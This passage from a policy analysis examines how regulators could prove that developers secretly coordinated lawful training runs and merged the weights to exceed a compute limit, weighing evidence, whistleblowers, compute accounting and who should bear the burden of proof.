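A convincing match shows that D's model contains weights descended from B's. It doesn't show who merged them, since anyone could have downloaded B's file. Account records would be better evidence of who did the merge. D may also have started from somebody else's merge without using B's file directly.

The match also doesn't show how much compute the training used. None of these tests can show what B intended, because B's weights would look the same in D's model whether B had planned the merge or had never heard of D.

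### Signs of a common plan

One way to judge a piece of evidence is to ask how much more often it would turn up if there were a plan:

odds of a plan afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence with a plan ÷ chance without one)

A shared base model is poor evidence of planning by this measure. The 176 models in *Witness Overlap* came from more than 80 organisations but only 16 families, so unconnected developers often use the same base. Almost every merge made by averaging has a shared base, whether or not it was planned, so the ratio is about 1. If one in a hundred merges above the limit was planned, finding a shared base leaves the chance of a plan at about 1 per cent.

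Similar training methods are weak evidence too, since developers copy settings from published recipes. The tests on weights also wouldn't detect similar methods. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data with the same recipe but from different random starting weights, and their tests correctly classified the pair as independent. An investigator would need the training records for B and C to learn whether they used the same settings.

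Shared data is stronger evidence of a plan if nobody has published it. Suppose B's and C's models repeat the same odd mistakes from a private dataset, and that this happens in half of planned merges but only 1 per cent of others. The shared mistakes are then 50 times as likely if the merge was planned, which raises the chance of a plan from 1 to about 34 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how evidence can justify an investigation and still be far too weak for a penalty. The shared mistakes may also have an innocent explanation, such as a data broker who sold the same files to both.

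Release timing is usually weak evidence, because many developers fine-tune a new base within weeks of its release, and a merged model can appear within an hour of the models it combines. But if D uploaded its model before C published, and the weights show that D's model contains C's, D must have obtained C's weights privately. This would be some of the best evidence a regulator could find in the files themselves. Evidence that B and C both started from an unpublished version of A's base would be similarly strong.

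A common funder is weak evidence that the releases were planned together, because large companies and foundations support many projects. A contract under which the funder pays B for one part and C for another would be much stronger evidence. Messages in which the developers discuss the limit and divide the work would be stronger still.

#### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Someone inside one of the companies might report the plan. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for many kinds of claim, and note that both have strong precedents. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are less sure. They think whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and that interviews depend on how well people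 lie.

A planned merge is especially hard to uncover because only one person at each of the four developers has to know about it, whereas a secret data centre needs a large staff. Everyone else at B and C could honestly believe they were working on an ordinary release.

Intelligence agencies could intercept the messages, but Baker and colleagues note that intelligence is hard for outsiders to verify. It may be more useful for deciding where to inspect than for proving a case the accused must be able to answer.

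### Checking declared training

Proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on chips and training runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited run. Inspectors could check the register by rerunning parts of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. Most of the methods they discuss still need years of development.

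Rerunning part of B's training could confirm which base B started from, which data it used and roughly how much compute it spent. That would make the deduplicated count more reliable. But all three runs in the example are lawful, and even verifying each one perfectly would give an inspector no evidence of an agreement.

Scher and Thiergart consider developers who spread a run over many small sites. One promising countermeasure is to restrict the connections between groups of chips, so that the chips can be used to answer users' questions but can't exchange the constant updates that joint training normally requires. This wouldn't stop B and C, who don't need to exchange anything while they train.

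Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking declared uses of compute and looking for undeclared ones. Neither task includes checking whether two permitted runs belong together. Their methods are also meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but B and C could each finish their run in about two days on 1,000 H100 chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. They list the one by Harack and colleagues as combining approval before training with cryptographic proof of what a developer ran, surprise inspections, interviews and protection for whistleblowers. None of the categories in their comparison covers merging or where weights came from. Approval before training could still help, because the approval files would show whether B and C had named the same data or partner.

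For the EU, Erben and colleagues discuss protecting whistleblowers, monitoring large computing clusters and checking whether different methods of measuring compute agree. They also say cloud companies might be able to confirm a customer's usage without seeing its model. Their study covers merging as a question of how to count compute, but two matching measurements of B's run would not show whether B had a deal with C.

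A regulator could also compare a model's declared compute with its performance and question the developer if the model seems too good for that amount of compute. Merging makes such a gap hard to interpret, because it may result from hidden training, distillation or an honest merge. Testing the model's ancestry would be a sensible next step.

### Who should have to prove what

D should have to prove which models it merged, because it knows which files it combined and can keep a list of them and their proportions with almost no effort. An inspector could then repeat the merge on an ordinary computer and compare the result with the published file, which is far easier than rerunning any training.

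If D refuses, the regulator could reasonably hold that against D. Baker and colleagues mention that a refusal to cooperate could create a presumption of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or count as a breach of procedure in itself. Treating it as a breach of procedure seems fairer to a hobbyist who has just lost the notes.

B and C would find it much harder to prove that they had no agreement. A provider that the EU presumes to have a highly capable model can use test scores to contest that, but no equivalent test could show that B and C never spoke to D. Even if B handed over all its messages, the regulator could still suspect an unrecorded conversation.

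Suppose the law presumed a common plan whenever models with a shared base exceeded the limit together, and let the developers rebut it. The alternative is to make the regulator prove the agreement. The two rules work out differently in the four versions of the example:

| Version | Presumption that developers can rebut | Regulator must prove an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger merges independent releases | A, B and C must prove that they had no plan | A, B and C are safe |
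| Developers follow the same public recipe | They can point to the recipe, but may not convince everyone | They are safe, unless they knowingly answered an invitation to exceed the limit |
| An open project announces its merge | The presumption is correct but unnecessary | The announcement is the proof |
| Developers secretly divide the work | They must find an innocent explanation, and a public recipe offers one | They escape unless messages, payments or a witness turn up |

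The presumption most harms the developers in the first version, who have done nothing wrong. It is of limited use against the conspirators, who can prepare their explanation in advance. Requiring the regulator to provide proof protects innocent developers, but many secret plans would go undiscovered.

A compromise would be to shift the burden of proof to the developers only after the regulator had found something that independent developers rarely have in common, such as private access to weights before release or payments for matching parts. The developers would then have to explain that specific fact, which is much easier than proving that they never agreed on anything. A shared base, a similar recipe or a compute total just below the limit wouldn't be enough to shift the burden.

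The standard of proof could also depend on the consequences. Evidence that a plan more likely than not existed might be enough to make a group declare its combined compute or apply for approval. Punishing people for concealing a plan should require much stronger proof, close to the criminal standard where the penalties are severe.

If D had C's weights a week before their release, for instance, C might show that it had sent early copies to a dozen testers, including D. That should be a sufficient answer, unless the message with D's copy also mentioned B's model.
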